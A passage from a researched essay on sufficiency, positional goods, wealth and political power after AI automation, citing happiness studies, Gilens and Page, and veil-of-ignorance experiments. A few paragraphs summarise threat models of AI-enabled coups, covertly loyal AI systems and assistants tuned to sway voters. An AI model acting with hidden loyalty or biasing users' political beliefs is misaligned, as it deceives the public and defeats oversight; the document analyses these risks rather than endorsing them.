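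Later surveys also found that people care about rank more for some goods than for others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study of a random sample in Sweden in which income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were not. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) gave a large sample of Germans similar choices. Respondents most often chose relative advantage for household income and their children's IQ.

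These answers are hard to interpret. Solnick and Hemenway told respondents to assume the same prices in both worlds, but a cautious person might not believe it. If everyone else in a real country earned $200,000, somebody with $100,000 would struggle to buy a good home, so a preference for being ahead may have more to do with competition for scarce goods, as in the lakeside auction, than with envy. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* objects that the answers depend on how the survey is built and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many people care about rank to some extent, but poor evidence of how much income they would actually give up for it.

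### Neighbours, lotteries and cash transfers

Studies of how people feel about their actual lives don't rely on imaginary choices. "Neighbors as Negatives" (2005), by the economist Erzo Luttmer, combined data on local earnings with a national survey that interviewed thousands of Americans twice, several years apart. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income, and the link was stronger for people who socialized more with their neighbours. If that estimate applied to a whole country, an equal rise in everyone's income would make almost nobody happier. But the areas may have differed in other ways, and Luttmer studied gaps between ordinary earners who lived near one another, so his results may not apply to gaps as large as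 four hundred to one, which are rare among neighbours.

Ricardo Perez-Truglia found a cleaner test in Norway, where newspapers put everyone's tax records on searchable websites in 2001. This didn't change anyone's income, but it let neighbours look up each other's. His 2020 article reported that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Norway was already rich and had a generous welfare state, so the study is more relevant than most to a world in which everyone has enough. It also indicates that the harm depends on how visible incomes are, which governments can change more easily than the incomes themselves.

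The Dutch Postcode Lottery makes some people richer at random. Each week it draws one postcode, which covers about twenty households, and pays residents €12,500 for each ticket they bought. One of these ticket holders also wins a BMW. For a study published in 2011, Peter Kuhn and three co-authors surveyed winners, their neighbours and households elsewhere. Non-participants who lived next door to winners owned more cars than other non-participants, but the economists found no effect on neighbours' happiness about six months after the draw.

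The car purchases fit Hirsch's idea of people spending money to keep up. The lack of an effect on neighbors' happiness is weak evidence that other people's gains do no harm. The prize was too small to make even the winners happier, so it was unlikely to make their neighbors less happy.

Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro studied a programme in which the charity GiveDirectly gave money to randomly chosen households in Kenyan villages. Life satisfaction fell among people whose neighbours had become richer, especially among those who received nothing themselves, though the effect faded with time. The researchers found no separate effect of village inequality once they accounted for how a household's own wealth compared with others'.

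In a later experiment in Kenya, Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) followed one-off transfers of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 households across 653 villages. Households that received no money also consumed more, because recipients spent much of the money locally and their neighbours earned more as a result. Prices hardly rose, and there was no clear sign that non-recipients had become less happy. The gain to neighbours would be much smaller after full automation, because rich people would buy mostly what machines produce and their poorer neighbours would have little to sell. Rich and poor people would still bid against each other for land.

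### Whether happiness levels off

If extra income stopped making people happier above some level, that level would be a natural threshold for sufficiency. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton estimated that it was about $75,000 a year for Americans' day-to-day emotions. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth challenged this in 2021, using a phone app to ask some 33,000 employed Americans at random moments how they felt. Their average well-being kept rising beyond $75,000, by roughly the same amount each time income doubled.

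Killingsworth and Kahneman then analysed the data with Barbara Mellers. They found, according to the American think tank AEI, that happiness rises with income for most people, but for about a fifth it stops rising once their income reaches around $100,000. These people are unhappy for reasons such as bereavement or depression, which more money does not cure. The researchers had no data on people earning more than about $500,000.

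These results count against any threshold above which more income no longer benefits people, at least within the range studied. They don't show that economic growth will make everyone happier. An American on $400,000 has more money than one on $50,000 and also ranks higher, and the data cannot separate the effects of money and rank. If everyone's income rose eightfold, nobody would gain in rank. If Luttmer is right, much of the benefit would then disappear. If money itself makes people happier, doubling the income floor would add as much happiness as doubling the owners' incomes.

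### What would stay scarce

In June 2026 Patel asked Trammell, his co-author on the capital essay, and Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, what would remain scarce after AGI. Imas's answer was the "relational sector", meaning goods and services that customers value partly because a human is involved. AI could do a doctor's paperwork and even find the diagnosis, but patients might still pay extra for a person to deliver the news. In MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, concluded this was a mistake and started hiring more baristas per store.

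Imas also described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print did not change. Imas thinks buyers of the single print felt a connection with the artist. They may also have liked owning something that nobody else had. If so, the print is a positional good, and having more artists could not satisfy everyone.

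Trammell doubts that human services will take up much of the economy. He suggested that a medieval Mongolian economist might have expected people to get enough horses, yogurt and yurts and then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and spending on singers stayed negligible. If machines keep producing new kinds of goods, the rich may want those more than they want human attention.

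Human attention differs from land because everyone has some. If the rich bid up the price of an hour of company, someone living on the floor payment could no longer afford a companion from that payment alone, but could sell an hour of their own company and buy an hour of someone else's. People too old or ill to work cannot do this, and they need human care most. A floor measured in money could therefore leave them without enough care, even while it bought everyone plenty of manufactured goods.

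Land has no such compensation for people who don't already own any. Trammell and Patel don't expect the rich to bid up the prices of ordinary houses, which is bad for families whose wealth is in their home but good for anyone who just wants somewhere to live. People who want to live in particular places, such as the city where they grew up, would lose out.

Computing power may be scarce for some time too. According to Patel, an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had become available. Patel attributes the increase to smarter models, which made computing power more valuable. Factories can make more chips in the long run, but until supply catches up, owners who want computing power for their own projects can outbid people who want it for their personal assistants.

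Status is scarce by definition, but people don't all have to compete for the same kind. In *At least you're likable*, an essay responding to Imas, Willemyns discusses a television drama in which everyone competes for the same personal rating. She points out that a society that prizes human presence doesn't need a single ranking. A person can be an admired gardener and a terrible chess player. Having many rankings helps only if wealth doesn't become the one that counts everywhere.

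### Stronger and weaker AI agents

An AI agent, a system that pursues goals on a person's behalf, may become a more important positional good than education is now. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of advantage: whether people can get and use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. Quality includes reasoning, speed, reliability and access to outside tools and databases. Running many agents helps because they can explore different approaches at once, but each additional agent adds less if the agents are alike and their work overlaps.

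Sharp and colleagues argue that AI agents differ from earlier technologies because one person can direct the equivalent of a large workforce, and because agents can bargain or compete directly with other people's agents. In a negotiation between a company and a customer, the side with the weaker agent may get a worse deal. Companies could also mislead customers on a scale that no human sales team could match. But cheap consumer agents could compare prices, spot tricks and negotiate, which most people have no time to do now. There is still little real-world evidence about these effects.

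Whether a minimum standard is enough depends on the task. An agent that fills in a benefit claim correctly is no less useful because a neighbour has a better one. But in a legal dispute, as in the lakeside auction, an opponent's better agent may make yours less useful. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined capability. An agent with a capability of 1 wins 9% of the time against one with a capability of 10. If the weaker agent improves to 2 and the stronger to 100, the weaker side's chance falls to 2%, even though its agent is twice as capable.

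The formula is too pessimistic for simple cases. If a landlord has clearly broken a lease, any competent agent can prove it, and the landlord's thousand extra agents may not help. Sharp and colleagues likewise note that gains from better models may taper off, so a "good-enough" tier could serve most everyday purposes. Unequal agents would do the most harm where the outcome is uncertain, as in a complicated divorce or a negotiation over the sale of a business.

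Open models, which anyone can download and run, would narrow the difference in quality. In the conversation with Patel, Imas considered a world in which open models stay six to nine months behind the best models, so that everyone gets AGI soon after the leaders do. If progress is fast, a six-month delay could matter a lot to someone negotiating against a more advanced agent, even though it hardly matters to someone planning a holiday. Open models also wouldn't remove the difference in quantity, since a rich opponent can pay to run far more copies.

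Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal called "universal basic agency", which treats access to AI agents as a primary good in Rawls's sense, something people need whatever their aims in life. Everyone would be entitled to an effective agent, even if others had stronger agents or more of them. This sufficiency principle suits benefit claims better than divorces, where the outcome can also depend on how strong the other spouse's agent is.

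### Replies open to a sufficientarian

A sufficientarian can accept all this and say that the threshold should depend on what others have. In Cass's example of a very wealthy society, people need cashmere shirts and crocodile-leather shoes to be taken seriously, so anyone without them does not have enough. A relative threshold can also protect access to land. If every household spends the same fraction of its income on land by the lake, a floor set at a third of average income guarantees each household at least a third of an equal share of that land.

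Who counts as poor depends on how such a threshold is defined. Many official poverty lines are set at half of the median income, the income of the person in the middle. The median in B is 200, so the line is 100 and the poorest person, with 120, is above it. In D the median is 400 and the line is 200, so the same person is poor. This measure favours B because the median does not depend on how much the fifth person has. A line at a third of the mean does depend on it. That line would be 3,385 in B, where four people would fall below it, and 261 in D, where two would. Sufficientarians who are worried about fixed-supply goods therefore need a threshold based on the mean, and they can no longer hope that growth will make the floor cheap to provide.

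The other main reply is to stop money from buying these goods. A government could keep the lakeshore as a public park, lease the homes by lottery for ten years at a time, or give both sides in a court case equally strong agents. Cass calls such measures "depositionalization" and notes that having less than others may not be threatening if extra wealth buys only more consumer goods, not better health care, schooling or political influence.

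Taking goods off the market works well in some cases. A public beach, for example, gives everyone access without making anyone poorer. But a lottery for lakeside homes ignores how much each person wants one, and the government has to forbid winners from selling. If officials choose the tenants instead, people will compete for the officials' favour. Giving both sides equal AI agents in the courtroom would not stop the richer side from using a thousand others to prepare its case. The more goods a society takes off the market, the more such rules it needs, and at some point limiting the gap in wealth may be simpler.

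Governments can also try to weaken the link between wealth and self-respect. Norway's experience suggests that keeping incomes private would help. Cass discusses a proposal to encourage many separate clubs, sports and communities, so that more people do well in a group whose opinion they value. He doubts this is enough, because a person can be respected in a club and still be treated as inferior everywhere else.

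He argues that only equality works for one good, a person's standing as a citizen. High standing, like first place in a race, loses its value when it is shared more widely, so growth cannot give it to everyone. Removing the comparison between citizens would remove the good itself. For citizens to have equal standing, they must not only receive equal things but receive them because they are equals, and everyone must know this. Famous musicians and athletes don't threaten equal standing, and some differences in income may not either, but a class of people whom the law or everyday life treats as superior does. Anyone with less civic standing than others is a second-class citizen, so having enough of it means having as much as everyone else.

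## Studies of wealth and political power

Equal standing as a citizen includes having a say in how the country is governed. Everyone can have one vote, but most other ways of influencing a government cost money. If the few people who owned the machines could also decide what the government did, a guaranteed income would last only as long as they wanted it to. Critics of a guaranteed income with no limit on wealth therefore argue that this arrangement is unjust even while the payments arrive, because citizens do not govern as equals, and that it is unlikely to last.

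### Rawls and Robeyns on money and democracy

Rawls distinguished having a liberty from being able to use it. A rich person and a poor person may be equally free to travel, but the freedom is worth more to the rich one. Rawls accepted most such differences as long as the difference principle governed incomes. He made an exception for the political liberties, such as voting, speaking on public questions and running for office. He argued that society must guarantee their "fair value", meaning that people who are equally able and motivated should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and holding office, however rich they are.

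His reason was that political influence is scarce in the way a positional good is. A legislature has a fixed number of seats and voters have limited attention, so people with more money can crowd out people with less. In settlement B, the fifth person has 50,000 and the other four have 770 between them. If the fifth person spent 1% of this on politics, the others would have to spend 65% of their money to match it. In D they would have to spend 1.6%. Doubling the floor in B would barely change this.

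Rawls therefore rejected welfare-state capitalism, which guarantees a minimum income but often leaves wealth concentrated, as Huang and Manning note in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. He preferred a "property-owning democracy", in which most citizens have capital and skills of their own. A society that paid everyone a minimum income while a few people owned the AI systems would be an extreme case of what he rejected.

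Robeyns's democratic argument for a wealth limit starts from a similar worry. Following the philosopher Thomas Christiano, she describes several ways rich people can turn money into power. They can fund candidates who then owe them something. They can decide who is able to run, because a candidate without backers rarely gets far. They can buy newspapers and pay for research that supports their views. They can also use their economic position directly, for example by threatening to move a factory if a government passes a law they dislike. Robeyns also holds that people lose nothing that matters when they spend money above the riches line on politics.

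Robeyns considers the alternative of restricting political spending and leaving wealth alone. She doubts this would be enough, because much of the political influence of wealth comes through friendships, think tanks and media ownership, which election law hardly reaches. Whether she is right depends on how wealth affects government in practice.

### Gilens and Page's 1,779 policy questions

The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and his team collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For 1,779 of these questions, Gilens and Page estimated support for the change among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government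 made it within four years.

Bashir (2015) reprints Gilens and Page's main result. When Gilens and Page looked at each group separately, policy seemed to respond to all three. The coefficients, which measure how strongly adoption rises with a group's support, were 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. When they put all three groups into one model, the coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but fell to 0.03 for average citizens. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" and get what they want mainly when the affluent want it too. Many journalists reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

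Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same policies, which makes it hard to tell whose preferences the government is following. Across these questions, the two groups' levels of support have a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error.

Bashir tested how much this matters by generating artificial data with the same correlations. He gave the middle group a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, and applied a regression like Gilens and Page's. In more than 20% of trials, the estimated coefficient for the middle group was essentially zero. The method worked when he made the two groups' preferences less similar. Gilens replied in 2016 that the criticism was misplaced, as Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021) note in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*. Still, the simulation is a strong reason not to take the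 figure of 0.03 literally.

A simpler approach is to count who wins when middle-income and affluent Americans disagree. Bashir found 185 questions on which the two groups were on opposite sides, and the middle-income group got its way on 47%. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the rich win*, report that the two groups agree more than 90% of the time and that the rich win 53% of their disagreements. Both counts use Gilens's data, so they are not independent evidence.

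A group can also win without having influence. The government adopted only 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes, so a group that opposed all of them would have "won" two-thirds of the time even if lawmakers had ignored it. When the two groups disagree, middle-income Americans prefer the status quo more often than the affluent do. The 47% figure therefore contradicts the popular claim that the rich almost always win, but it does not show that lawmakers give the two groups equal attention.

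### A newer objection, and what it leaves standing

In other work, Gilens tried to get around the similarity of preferences between income groups by studying only policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that selecting policies this way created a false result through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. An invented example with four policies shows how this can happen.

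| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Trade deal | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Price control | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Wage subsidy | 90% | 50% | 30% |

The affluent like the tax credit and the trade deal more than the poor do, and whichever of the two has more support among the poor is more likely to pass. The same is true of the price control and the wage subsidy, which the poor like more than the affluent do. But when the four policies are pooled, the poor seem to have no influence, because the average chance of adoption is 30% whether 10%, 50% or 90% of them are in favour. Enns finds a pattern of this kind in Gilens's data and concludes that we have no good evidence that policymakers ignore people on low and middle incomes.

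However, the example doesn't show that the poor have influence. Each chance of adoption equals 5% plus half the support among the affluent, so lawmakers who ignored the poor would produce the same figures. So would lawmakers who gave both groups equal weight, if policies the affluent liked more had a 20-point advantage for some other reason. Enns acknowledges that Gilens's data are not enough to determine how responsiveness differs between income groups. But he finds that support among the public as a whole predicts policy change, even after accounting for the positions of business and other interest groups.

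He also points out that the "affluent" in these studies are not very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Page and Gilens suspected that much of the influence they had detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires. In a blog exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman found it hard to imagine that influence does not rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top. Enns agreed, but neither had data on it. The most famous study of wealth and power therefore provides almost no evidence about somebody like the fifth person in B, who has 250 times as much as the person in the middle.

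Looking at more studies gives a clearer picture of ordinary income differences. Elkjær and Klitgaard collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and compared how strongly political outcomes followed the preferences of different income groups:

| Who appears better represented | Rich compared with poor | Rich compared with middle |
|---|---|---|
| The rich | about 67% | about 60% |
| The other group | 12% | about 10% |
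| Roughly equal | 5% | 15% |
| Ambiguous | 18% | 14% |

Estimates of how much more influence the rich have than the poor depend heavily on method. The most extreme result is that outcomes follow the rich and go against the poor. Elkjær and Klitgaard estimate that the probability of finding this is 8% when researchers analyse each income group separately and 59% when they put several groups into one model. They also mention that richer people tend to know more about politics, so surveys may measure their preferences more accurately, which can make those preferences look more influential in a statistical model than they are. Governments probably do respond more to the rich than to the poor, but nobody has measured the difference well.

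Gilens and Enns also disagree about how reassuring it is when people get what they want by coincidence. Gilens has called this a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy". In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns accepts that it can be worrying but thinks he and Gilens differ about its extent and implications. Such coincidental agreement could become much less reliable after full automation. A family on $155,000 and a family in the middle of the income distribution both live mainly on wages, which is one reason they agree so often. The owners of the machines and the people living on payments from them would have opposite interests on the most important question, the size of the payments.

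### Inequality and the erosion of democracy

Rau and Stokes (2024) compared countries in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* and found that economic inequality is one of the strongest predictors of where and when elected governments weaken democratic institutions. The association holds for both income and wealth, and even rich, long-established democracies are at risk if they are very unequal. Rau and Stokes think the erosion of democracy is unlikely to be the cause of the inequality.

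Ansell and Samuels (2018) had earlier found no clear evidence that inequality harms the quality of democracy across countries. Inequality fell in Brazil in the 2000s, but democracy there did not improve, and democracy declined in Turkey without any obvious change in inequality. They argue that democracies protect property better than dictatorships do, so rich people have little reason to undermine democracy. Individual cases can't refute a statistical tendency, and Rau and Stokes had more recent democratic erosion to study. Still, the disagreement shows that the result depends on the choice of countries, years and measures.

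Even a firm correlation would not show that inequality weakens institutions, because nobody can assign inequality to countries at random, and something else, such as weak courts, might produce both great fortunes and fragile institutions. If inequality is the cause, the remedy depends on how it does the damage. A generous floor could protect democracy if poor people lose faith in it because their lives are hard, but it would do little if the rich use their money to weaken the institutions that restrain them. A mixture is also possible, in which people resent the gap itself and vote for leaders who promise to tear the system down.

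No country in these studies resembles a fully automated one. The citizens of these countries worked and paid taxes, and no country has ever recorded income inequality as high as Trammell and Patel think possible. Ansell and Samuels's argument also might not hold under full automation, because owners who could defend their property with their own machines would depend less on a democratic state to protect it.

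Democracy can also weaken without anybody attacking it. According to *Political inequality* (2023), the gap in voter turnout between rich and poor is growing more because poor people see less and less benefit in voting than because voting is difficult for them. Enns worries that mistaken claims that poor people are powerless could discourage more of them from voting. If fewer vote, politicians have less reason to help them, which would confirm the belief that they are powerless.

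### Election spending by billionaires and AI companies

The very rich pay for a growing share of spending on American elections. The Washington Post calculated in 2025 that the hundred wealthiest Americans paid for about 0.25% of the cost of federal elections in 2000 and about 7.5% in 2024. Elon Musk alone spent more than $290 million in 2024, roughly 0.1% of his wealth at the time, mostly to help elect Donald Trump. For a household with $200,000 in wealth, the same fraction would be $200, which fits Robeyns's claim that political spending costs the richest people very little.

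AI companies and their investors became major donors before the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

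These sums show how much donors are willing to pay, but not what they get in return. Donors often back candidates who would have won anyway, and a winner may agree with a donor for other reasons. Candidates with rich supporters also sometimes lose. Gelman's example is Andrew Cuomo in the 2025 election for mayor of New York.

Spending by donors on opposite sides may partly cancel out, but it may still determine which issues are contested. One commenter on Gelman's blog hypothesised that the richest 1% disagree among themselves, and that proposals reach the political agenda only if some of that group support them. This would be hard to test, but it points to a gap in the survey evidence, because pollsters mostly ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing. If no major donor wanted to share ownership of the machines, the idea might never become a survey question.

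### When governments no longer need their citizens

Besides their votes, ordinary people have had power because governments and employers need them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist paying, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that industrialization helped spread democracy by giving economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organize.

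AI could take this power away. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare the result to the "resource curse", the tendency of some states rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government that depends on taxing workers has a reason to pay for schools and roads, because educated, healthy workers produce more. A government funded by oil can do without those workers. They argue that once AI does the work, every powerful institution could be in the same position and lose its incentive to invest in ordinary people.

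Huang and Manning argue that governments are accountable to citizens partly because citizens fund them through taxes, and that people who only receive money from the state may come to resemble clients more than stakeholders. Employers who don't need a large workforce would also have less reason to compromise with workers.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from governments to the economy and culture. All three have served human interests partly because they could not run without human labour, spending and attention. As AI replaces these, competition rewards the organizations that rely least on people. Ordinary people can lose influence without anyone planning a takeover. They lose a little whenever a ministry gives decisions to AI because it is cheaper, or a company serves other AI-run companies because they are the best customers.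 Losses in one area also make losses in the others harder to correct. For example, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to regulate them on the public's behalf.

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups warns of a faster route to power, in which someone could take control without first being rich. It argues that leaders have always needed many people's cooperation to seize or keep power, and that AI systems able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this restraint. The danger is greatest if a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems, or if those systems are secretly loyal to them.

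These arguments explain why past experience may be a poor guide, but they are not evidence about the future. The oil comparison is also weaker than it looks. Huang and Manning describe how Norway taxes oil at 78%, puts the proceeds in a national fund and has kept inequality among the lowest in the world. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in the 1960s. Its example suggests that a windfall's effect on a country depends on who controls the government when the money arrives.

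### Support for people who do not work

Rich countries already support many people who produce nothing for sale. About half of Americans have no job, including children, students, carers, people with disabilities and pensioners. Pensioners receive some of the largest public benefits, although no employer needs them and they could not win a war. They do well because they vote in large numbers, and because working people have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

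State support for pensioners is good evidence that governments can care for people without needing their labour, but weaker evidence that they would continue to do so if they needed nobody's labour. Pensioners' votes count because officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result, and these people all currently have families among the voters. Many pensioners also paid into the system when they worked. After full automation, sympathy between workers and non-workers could no longer protect a guaranteed minimum, although sympathy among people who all depended on it might be stronger.

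Trammell and Patel warn that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolution without popular support. But they think that as long as democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier, because the state would no longer have to let people keep a large share of their earnings to encourage hard work. Voters also regard inequality from inherited capital as less just than inequality from work.

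They argue that democracy can survive even if people are no longer necessary for production, and compare the problem to physical fitness. People used to get exercise from their work. When work stopped providing it, the solution was to go to the gym, not to bring back heavy labour. Similarly, a society could deliberately create the balance of power that mass employment used to create by accident.

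Their suggestion for how to do this is less convincing. They point out that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed, and that AI may let many people do some damage. They hope this will be enough to demand a say in how laws are written, but not enough to "bring the world to its knees". But a majority that wants a higher floor needs a way to act together, whereas a single reckless person could release a virus. The rich may also have the best defences. Better ways to do this would give the public as a whole a veto, for example by requiring several independent bodies to approve any order to military AI, or by spreading voting shares in the companies that run the machines.

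Such protection matters more over long periods. If there is a 1% chance each year that the people in power abolish the floor for good, the floor has a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 90% over a century and 37% over a millennium. Today a government that abolishes pensions can expect strikes, lost tax revenue and perhaps a mutiny, and a later government can restore the pensions. Without that resistance, a decision to abolish the floor could be permanent.

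### Insulating politics without capping wealth

A sufficientarian can accept that citizens need roughly equal political influence and still oppose a limit on wealth. The government could instead prevent wealth from giving people more influence by restricting what anybody spends on elections, paying for campaigns with public money and making every vote count equally. Seattle, for example, sends residents four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. If such measures worked perfectly, the fifth person in B could keep 50,000 and have no more political influence than the person with 120.

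Insulation has several advantages over a cap. A country can regulate its own elections without the worldwide agreement that a steep capital tax might need. Insulation does not slow growth, and it lets people spend their money on anything except politics. Automation could also make public funding easier. A 1% tax on the fifth person's fortune would raise 500, enough to match everything that person spent in the earlier example.

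Experience so far is not very encouraging, however. In much of Europe, campaign money matters less and unions are stronger than in the United States. If money were the main reason governments listen more to the rich, Europe should have narrower gaps in responsiveness. But Elkjær and Klitgaard found that studies of other developed democracies report wider gaps than American studies do. Research on Germany and the Netherlands closely reproduces Gilens's results.

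One explanation is that rich people's influence comes mostly from other sources, such as higher turnout or politicians who share their background, in which case spending rules would not equalize it. Another is that the measured gaps partly overstate their influence, which would leave less for the rules to remove. In a study of Denmark, Elkjær concluded that affluent Danes seem more influential because they are better informed and tend to want policies that governments would adopt anyway. None of the studies include people with enormous fortunes, so they can't show that strict rules are useless against such a person.

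Law can also block attempts to insulate politics from wealth. The US Supreme Court has held since 1976 that limits on independent political spending violate freedom of speech, and in 2010 it extended this protection to companies. The US could cap such spending only if the court reversed these rulings or the constitution were amended.

### Where insulation would break down

Spending rules depend on officials being able to recognize political spending. The owner of an AI assistant that millions of voters consult could adjust it to change what they believe about a tax, without buying any advertisements. The government could require assistants to be neutral and test whether they are. But the testers would need access to the systems, enough expertise to find a subtle bias, and AI tools that did not come from the company they were testing.

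The rules would also fail if the people enforcing them depended on the people they were supposed to restrain. If the courts, the tax authority and the police all ran on systems from two companies, a judge could order one of the owners to stop funding a party, but that owner might control the machines that would carry out the order. The rules also don't stop an owner from threatening the whole economy. Today a company that closes its factories loses skilled workers to its rivals. A company that produced most of a country's food, medicine and electricity with its own robots would not have that problem, and could make the government back down by threatening to stop production.

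A wealth limit would reduce some of these dangers by making it harder for one person to own both the assistants and the machines that courts rely on, and it would still work if election rules failed. But the legislature that passes spending rules would also have to pass the limit, so owners who could defeat one could probably defeat the other. People can also control far more than they own, as some founders of AI companies do through shares with extra votes. A president who commanded a robotic army would be dangerous even without being rich. Limits on wealth therefore need to come with limits on how much control any owner or official can hold.

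Timing may matter more than the choice of method. Huang and Manning argue that by the time redistribution seems urgent, the people who control the AI economy may be strong enough to avoid taxes, and everyone else may be too weak to make them pay. They propose spreading access to capital, computing power and skills before then. Insulation has the same problem, since it is easiest to introduce while the owners still need workers and customers, and hardest when it is most needed.

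Relying on insulation alone is easiest to defend in a country with many competing AI companies, courts and security forces that do not depend on any of them, and owners who cannot shut down essential production. If those conditions fail, the owners can withdraw even a generous floor, and limiting how much any one of them owns or controls is a reasonable precaution. The research does not establish what the limit should be, because nobody has compared otherwise similar societies with ratios of 20 to 1 and 400 to 1. A figure such as the one that separates D from B would therefore have to be a cautious guess, which the government could revise as long as voters still controlled the government.

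## Experiments and surveys on which principle people and AI models choose

Rawls argued that principles of justice are fair if people would agree to them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. He expected them to choose the difference principle. The economist John Harsanyi, who had proposed a similar thought experiment earlier, expected them to choose the highest average well-being. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by asking people to pick a rule for distributing incomes before they know their own.

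### Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups of five

The best-known test is a series of experiments on students in Canada, the United States and Poland. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) reports early results, and *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the whole series.

Students in groups of five read about four rules. The highest-minimum rule, a simple form of the difference principle, maximizes the lowest income. The highest-average rule maximizes the average income regardless of how incomes are spread. The floor rule maximizes the average while leaving nobody below a stated minimum. The range rule maximizes the average while keeping the gap between the top and bottom incomes within a stated number of dollars. Groups could also propose their own rules.

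The booklet used this example. The averages assume that the five classes, from highest to lowest, contain 5%, 10%, 50%, 25% and 10% of people.

| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Average | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | $20,750 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $13,000 | $19,150 | $15,000 |
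| 3 | $31,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $19,850 | $17,000 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $18,050 | $6,000 |

The highest-average rule selects distribution 1, and the highest-minimum rule selects distribution 4. A floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3, because it excludes distributions 1 and 2, and distribution 3 has a higher average than distribution 4. A range limit of $17,000 also selects distribution 3. But a stricter limit of $15,000 selects distribution 2, where the poorest class has $1,000 less than in distribution 3. Narrowing the gap can therefore lower the minimum, which may have discouraged some students from choosing the range rule.

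After passing a short test on the rules, each student chose a rule in four practice rounds and drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned the student to an income class and listed what every other rule would have paid. The experimenters paid $1 for each $10,000 of income, so pay for the poorest class differed by 30 cents between distributions 1 and 4.

The group then discussed the rules, for about 25 minutes on average, and tried to choose one unanimously by secret ballot. The students knew that this round would pay more, but not which distributions were available. If they agreed, the experimenters drew a distribution that fitted their rule and gave each student a random place in it. If they did not, the experimenters drew from all the distributions.

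### Broad support for a floor

Of the 34 groups in the original version, 27 agreed on a rule. Of those, 23 (85%) chose the floor rule, 2 the range rule, 1 the highest minimum and 1 the highest average. The seven groups that did not agree were all in Poland, where the experimenters asked for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer then varied the experiment. They widened the spread of incomes in the practice rounds, gave students a $40 credit that they could lose but not increase, or removed every mention of justice from the instructions. In another version, students chose a rule before they knew what the task would be, then earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Across all 88 groups, 63 chose the floor rule, 10 the highest average, 7 the range rule and 1 the highest minimum.

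These results count against both Rawls's prediction and Harsanyi's. The philosopher R. M. Hare had suggested that people might choose a floor instead, as a kind of insurance. People insure their houses against fire because they could not afford to replace them, but they don't arrange everything else in their lives to make the worst outcome as good as possible. Once a floor has ruled out disaster, people may prefer a higher average to a further small gain at the bottom.

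The students' own reasons were similar. They worried that without a floor people would go hungry or turn to crime, and that too high a floor would discourage work. One student wanted everyone to have the basics and added, "After that I don't really care", which is close to Frankfurt's negative thesis. Another opposed a range limit "because that's going to keep us low".

Of the 76 groups that had to reach a unanimous decision and did, only 20 chose a rule that was every member's own favourite. But the floor rule was already popular before any discussion, when 57% of students ranked it first and 13% ranked the range rule first. By the time the discussions began, 29 of the 54 students who had first favoured the range rule had switched away from it, and 15 others had switched to it.

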